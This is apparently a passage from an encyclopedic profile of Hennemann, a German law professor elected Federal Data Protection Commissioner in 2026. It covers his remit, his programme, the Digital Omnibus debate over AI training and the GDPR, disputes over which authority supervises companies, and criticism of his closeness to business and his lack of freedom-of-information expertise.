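He wrote three chapters for an Oxford University Press handbook on international economic law (2025), two of which have AI in their titles. Trade agreements affect AI because some limit a government's right to keep data within the country or to demand the source code of foreign software. Such clauses help companies that work across borders, but they can hinder an authority that wants to inspect an AI system. In 2024 he had published a chapter on African data protection laws and AI. Where a country has no separate AI statute, its data protection law may be one of the few laws that apply to a system trained on personal data.

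Hennemann's writing on AI regulation covers competition law, automated decisions, trade rules and access to data. His work on automated decisions includes a chapter with Lea Katharina Kumkar (2020) on robo-advice, in which software recommends investments or insurance. Data access is less directly linked to AI regulation, because access rules help to decide who can train an AI system. None of the books, chapters and journal articles in his list of January 2026 has a title about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or catastrophic risk. *Datenrealpolitik* does contain one example from military AI, in which photos that users upload to an app from an authoritarian state help to train autonomous weapons.

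## Federal data protection commissioner: his programme and the objections

In 2022 Hennemann hoped that the European Data Protection Board would interpret the GDPR in a more modern way. Since 1 October 2026 he has been able to argue for this on the board itself, where he represents Germany as Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI). His supervisory remit within Germany is narrower than his title suggests.

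### What the commissioner supervises

After Hennemann was elected for a five-year term, the University of Freiburg described the job as monitoring federal authorities, advising policymakers and informing the public. These authorities include the ministries, the Federal Police and the Federal Employment Agency. Among private companies, the office mainly supervises telecoms and postal firms. The data protection authorities of the sixteen states supervise almost all other companies, as well as state police forces, schools and town halls. A complaint about an online shop in Hamburg therefore normally goes to Hamburg's commissioner.

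His powers depend on whom he is dealing with. He can order a phone company to change how it handles data, and he can fine it. He can give orders to most federal authorities but can't fine them, and he can only lodge formal objections against the intelligence services. When a federal authority refuses a freedom of information request, he can mediate but can't make it hand over the file.

### From nomination to office

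In May 2024 the Bundestag had elected Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, Hennemann's co-editor on the data law commentaries, as federal data protection commissioner for five years. She announced her resignation on 17 March 2026 and gave up the post for health reasons (Hausding, 2026, *Bundestag wählt neuen Datenschutzbeauftragten*). The CDU/CSU group, the larger partner in the governing coalition, proposed Hennemann, and the Social Democrats (SPD) agreed to vote for him.

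Politicians have often held the office. Rath's *Neuer Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2026) mentions Peter Schaar, a former chair of the Hamburg Greens, and two former members of the Bundestag, Andrea Voßhoff of the CDU and Ulrich Kelber of the SPD. Specht-Riemenschneider belonged to no party, although the Free Democrats and the Greens had put her forward. Hennemann is the second law professor in a row.

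Hennemann received 391 votes on 25 June 2026, more than the 316 needed for a majority of all 630 members. The two coalition groups together have about 328 seats, so even if all their members voted for him, about sixty opposition members must have done so too.

Hennemann took office at a time that Kulbatzki (2026, *Neuer Bundesdatenschutzbeauftragter*) called turbulent in both German and European politics. The coalition had announced data protection reforms in the interests of business, and the EU was negotiating changes to the GDPR. A few days earlier Chancellor Friedrich Merz had said that Germany must finally unlock its "data treasure" to stay competitive.

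### The programme of October 2026

Hennemann presented three priorities to the capital's press corps on 6 October. He wants to help modernise the state and to strengthen digital sovereignty, meaning the ability of Germany and the EU to run their own digital systems without depending on suppliers elsewhere. He also wants to assess major technological leaps early, above all new generations of AI. The Bundestag news item *Bundesdatenschutzbeauftragter Hennemann stellt sich vor* (2026) listed the same priorities two days later.

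Hennemann proposes to give advice early. He said that his office should explain what is possible and how to do it, as well as what is forbidden, as beck-aktuell's *Neuer Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2026) reports. He promised the same constructive advice to the legislature and wanted closer cooperation with other regulators. Early advice can save money. For example, if two authorities plan to share records so that a parent need not submit the same birth certificate twice, they can limit who sees the data while they design the system. Rebuilding it afterwards costs far more. But a supervisor who has advised on a design may find it awkward to condemn the result.

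When asked how strict he would be, Hennemann said he would be neither especially harsh nor especially lax. He wanted data traffic that "flows well, but by rules", according to Dachwitz (2026), in *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen*. He added that the law's balance also means that some uses of data are not allowed. In his view, AI needs "stop signs" too, according to the headline of dpa-AFX's *Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2026).

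Two days later the newspaper *taz* asked whether he would become a commissioner for data use, a term the coalition agreement had floated adding to the office's title. He replied that he saw no opposition between protection and use and called them two sides of the same coin (Rath 2026, *Datenschutzbeauftragter Hennemann*). This answer gives less weight to the conflicts between the goals of data policy, which he had stressed in *Datenrealpolitik*. The GDPR does pursue both aims, so his description fits the law as a whole. It helps less in a single case, where either the company may use the data or the person may stop it.

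### The data code and the Digital Omnibus

Two reform ideas from Hennemann's last years as a professor now directly concern his office. One is a German data code, which he argued for in 2024 and again in 2025 with Christiane Wendehorst, a Vienna law professor who had co-chaired the German government's Data Ethics Commission. In the German tradition, a code gathers the law on a subject into one ordered statute with common definitions, as the Civil Code does for private law.

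A German code could bring together the law that the EU leaves to Germany, such as the Federal Data Protection Act, the rules on public-sector data and the many special provisions for fields like health and research. It could not incorporate the GDPR or the Data Act, because EU regulations apply directly and member states may not rewrite them. State law is a further obstacle. A research team that wants to combine patient records from hospitals in several states currently has to work through different state hospital laws as well. A federal code could not simply replace these laws, since the states have their own legislative powers. Without the states' cooperation, it might consolidate only federal law.

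The other idea is EU reform. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify and amend EU digital laws. In an article in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that month, Hennemann and Jürgen Kühling, a law professor in Regensburg, called on the EU to slim down its law. Hennemann welcomed the package in the article, according to *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt*. Three years earlier he had thought GDPR reform unrealistic. In October 2026, while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, he expressed "great understanding" for reforming the regulation after ten years and said that it had to become easier to understand and apply. He also expressly welcomed the debates on the Omnibus and the data code.

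### Whether simplification weakens rights

Data protection authorities, researchers and civil society groups have criticised the Omnibus as an attack on the GDPR and the AI Act. They worry that a change presented as simplification can reduce what the law protects.

The Commission's proposed definition of personal data shows how this could happen. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with code numbers, keeps the key and passes the records to a software company. Under the proposal, the records would not be personal data for the company if it had no realistic means of identifying the patients, even though the hospital could. Most of the GDPR would then not apply to the company's use of them. Supporters can cite the Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling that coded data are not always personal data for every recipient. Critics say the proposal goes further than the ruling. They also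 fear that companies would judge for themselves whether they can identify anyone, and that patients would have no right to find out.

The package would also change Articles 12 and 13 of the GDPR, on which Hennemann has written commentary since 2018. The Commission wants to let companies refuse requests for access to data if the person is abusing the right for purposes unrelated to data protection. It also wants to relax the duty to inform people in simple, low-risk relationships, such as that between a craftsman and a customer. Small businesses would save some paperwork, but employees in a dispute with their employer often use access requests to obtain evidence, and it is not obvious that this is abuse.

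Hennemann answers the general objection by arguing that clear and workable rules protect people better than rules nobody can follow. This is plausible for the information duties, since few customers read long privacy notices. The argument is weaker for the definition of personal data, where the law would become clearer partly by covering less data. Dachwitz also objects that the GDPR's problem lies in enforcement. Journalists at netzpolitik.org, where he works, and at the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk have investigated data brokers and shown how hard it is to enforce the existing rules against the trade in personal data. Simpler wording would help little unless the authorities also had the staff and the will to act.

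### AI training

Hennemann told the press in October that he hoped the reform would remove legal uncertainty about AI training. A company that trains a language model on text from the internet inevitably collects information about people. It can't ask millions of them for consent, so it usually relies on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires it to weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned. Authorities and courts may weigh these interests differently. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users, although a consumer organisation had argued that this broke EU law.

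Sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, cause more difficulty. The GDPR bans their use unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. A forum post in which someone mentions a diagnosis could in principle make part of a training set unlawful.

The Commission proposed to state explicitly that legitimate interests can justify developing and running AI systems, and to give people an unconditional right to object. It also proposed an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite efforts to keep them out. Developers would have to remove any such data they found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep them out of the system's answers.

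This would settle much of the matter for developers. The person who wrote the forum post would gain less, because a right to object is little use to someone who doesn't know that a company has copied the post. Removing a person's data from a finished model is also technically difficult. Stricter rules could end the uncertainty just as well, so wanting clarity does not by itself favour either side. Hennemann probably has the more permissive solution in mind, with the "stop signs" for particular uses, since he welcomed the Omnibus.

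Hennemann's influence over AI training is mostly indirect, because a state authority normally supervises it in Germany unless the developer is a telecoms company or a federal authority. He can advise the federal government on its position in Brussels and its own use of AI, and help draft the European Data Protection Board's guidelines.

### Who should supervise companies

The federal government wants to move the supervision of companies from the state authorities to the BfDI. Hennemann called this "expedient", provided his office grows accordingly. His predecessor took the same position. The states and their data protection authorities reject the plan and would prefer to improve supervision within the federal structure. When the Bundestag elected Hennemann, Brandstätter (2026) described Germany's present regime as fragmented and noted that the state authorities were urging caution, in *New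 German data privacy chief selected amid growing debate about reform*.

The argument for a single authority is consistency. Two competing insurers in Munich and Cologne may get different answers from their state authorities on whether the same software is lawful. The authorities coordinate their positions in a joint conference, but its resolutions do not bind them. The internet industry association eco (2026) responded to the election by calling for a "modernisation drive" in supervision.

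The state authorities, however, have experience and local contacts, and most of the companies they deal with are small. A transfer would put that knowledge at risk for some years. It would also remove a safeguard, since one authority's mistaken reading of the law currently affects only one state. The states' proposal to improve coordination would avoid this loss, and binding majority decisions in the joint conference could bring much of the consistency that companies want. Hennemann, like any head of an authority, may be suspected of wanting his own to grow. But in 2022, before he headed one, he argued against giving data protection authorities responsibility for much of the new data legislation.

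### Closeness to business

The dispute over supervision also affects how much weight the most common criticism of Hennemann deserves. Dachwitz wrote in June that he is seen as an advocate of business-oriented data protection who treats data as an economic good. Industry's reaction fits this description. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital companies, hoped for an interpretation of data protection that promotes innovation. On the day of Hennemann's press conference, its representative Dehmel said that business had "high" expectations of him, according to a second Bitkom statement (2026).

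Industry applause for Hennemann reflects hopes that he could still disappoint. Bitkom called his approach practical and pragmatic "like his predecessor". That predecessor, Specht-Riemenschneider, also had a reputation for favouring innovation, but in June 2025 her office fined Vodafone's German company 45 million euros for poor control of its sales partners and weaknesses in how it verified customers. Not all of Hennemann's academic work favours industry either, since he had supported special rules against unfair data clauses in consumer contracts.

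For now, the criticism has limited practical relevance because his office does not supervise most companies. If the government moves their supervision to his office, his interpretation of the GDPR will affect nearly every business in the country, and no state authority will be able to apply a stricter one.

His first public disagreements were with the government. The coalition had presented a reform of intelligence law that would give the foreign and domestic services extensive new powers and take some oversight away from the BfDI. It wanted to pass the reform before the end of 2026. Hennemann repeated his predecessor's constitutional objections. People under secret surveillance usually don't know about it and so cannot go to court, which is why the Federal Constitutional Court has long required effective independent oversight. In the *taz* interview he said that the office "would have wished"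 to keep data protection supervision of the services, which sounds as if he expected to lose it.

Within a week of taking office, Hennemann contradicted the coalition that had just elected him. This is a modest sign of independence, because he adopted the office's existing position and most heads of an authority would object to losing powers. It is also little evidence of how he will treat companies, since the intelligence reform sets civil liberties against the state and involved no business interest. A decision against a large telecoms provider would be a better test.

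### Freedom of information

His title also covers freedom of information, the public's access to government files. Under the Freedom of Information Act, in force since 2006, anyone can ask a federal authority for official information without giving a reason. Dachwitz objected in June that Hennemann could show no expertise in this field. Hennemann's publications support the objection, since many deal with data protection and data use but none is devoted to freedom of information.

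The gap became important almost at once, because the coalition decided in the summer to narrow the act. *Informationsfreiheit im Grundgesetz verankern!*, published by the civil rights organisation Humanistische Union, reproduces the decision. The coalition wants to focus the right on individuals who have a legitimate interest and cannot get the information in another way. It is also considering limiting the right to Germans and EU citizens who live in Germany. If the law followed this wording, an environmental group could no longer apply in its own name, and a reporter would first have to justify the request.

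The government justifies its plan on security grounds. The coalition's reform paper, quoted by Germany's international broadcaster DW, cites the need to protect government data in "times of highly complex threats". But the act already exempts sensitive security information, and DW notes that journalists and campaign groups depend on the act. The conference of German information commissioners said the plan came close to abolishing the right to information at federal level, according to an announcement by Saxony's commissioner, *Informationsfreiheitsbeauftragte kritisieren Pläne der Bundesregierung zum Kahlschlag in der Informationsfreiheit* (2026).

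Hennemann took the same side. At his first press conference he warned against restricting the right, according to *Hennemann warnt vor Aushöhlung des Informationsfreiheitsrechts* (2026). That answers the fear that he would neglect this part of the job, but not the objection that he lacks expertise in it. He will have to rely on his staff for that at first. The coalition has promised to develop the act "in coordination with the BfDI", so he has a formal opportunity to influence the text. His predecessor went further and demanded a federal transparency act. Such laws typically require authorities to publish certain information without waiting for a request.

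### The selection procedure

Dachwitz also criticised the coalition for choosing Hennemann without a public advertisement or any other transparent procedure. The objection has some basis in law, because Article 53 of the GDPR requires member states to appoint the heads of data protection authorities "by means of a transparent procedure". It does not specify whether they must advertise the post.

In the government's favour, parliament elected Hennemann in a vote with a recorded count, and his qualifications in data protection are not in doubt. Party nominations are not new either, as the choice of Specht-Riemenschneider shows. But under German law the Bundestag elects the commissioner without a debate, so members could not question Hennemann in the chamber about freedom of information or his view of the Omnibus. The public also could not compare him with other candidates. Advertising the post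 and holding a public hearing would have required little effort and might well have led to the same result. It would also have helped him answer the suspicion that the coalition had picked a commissioner to suit its reforms.
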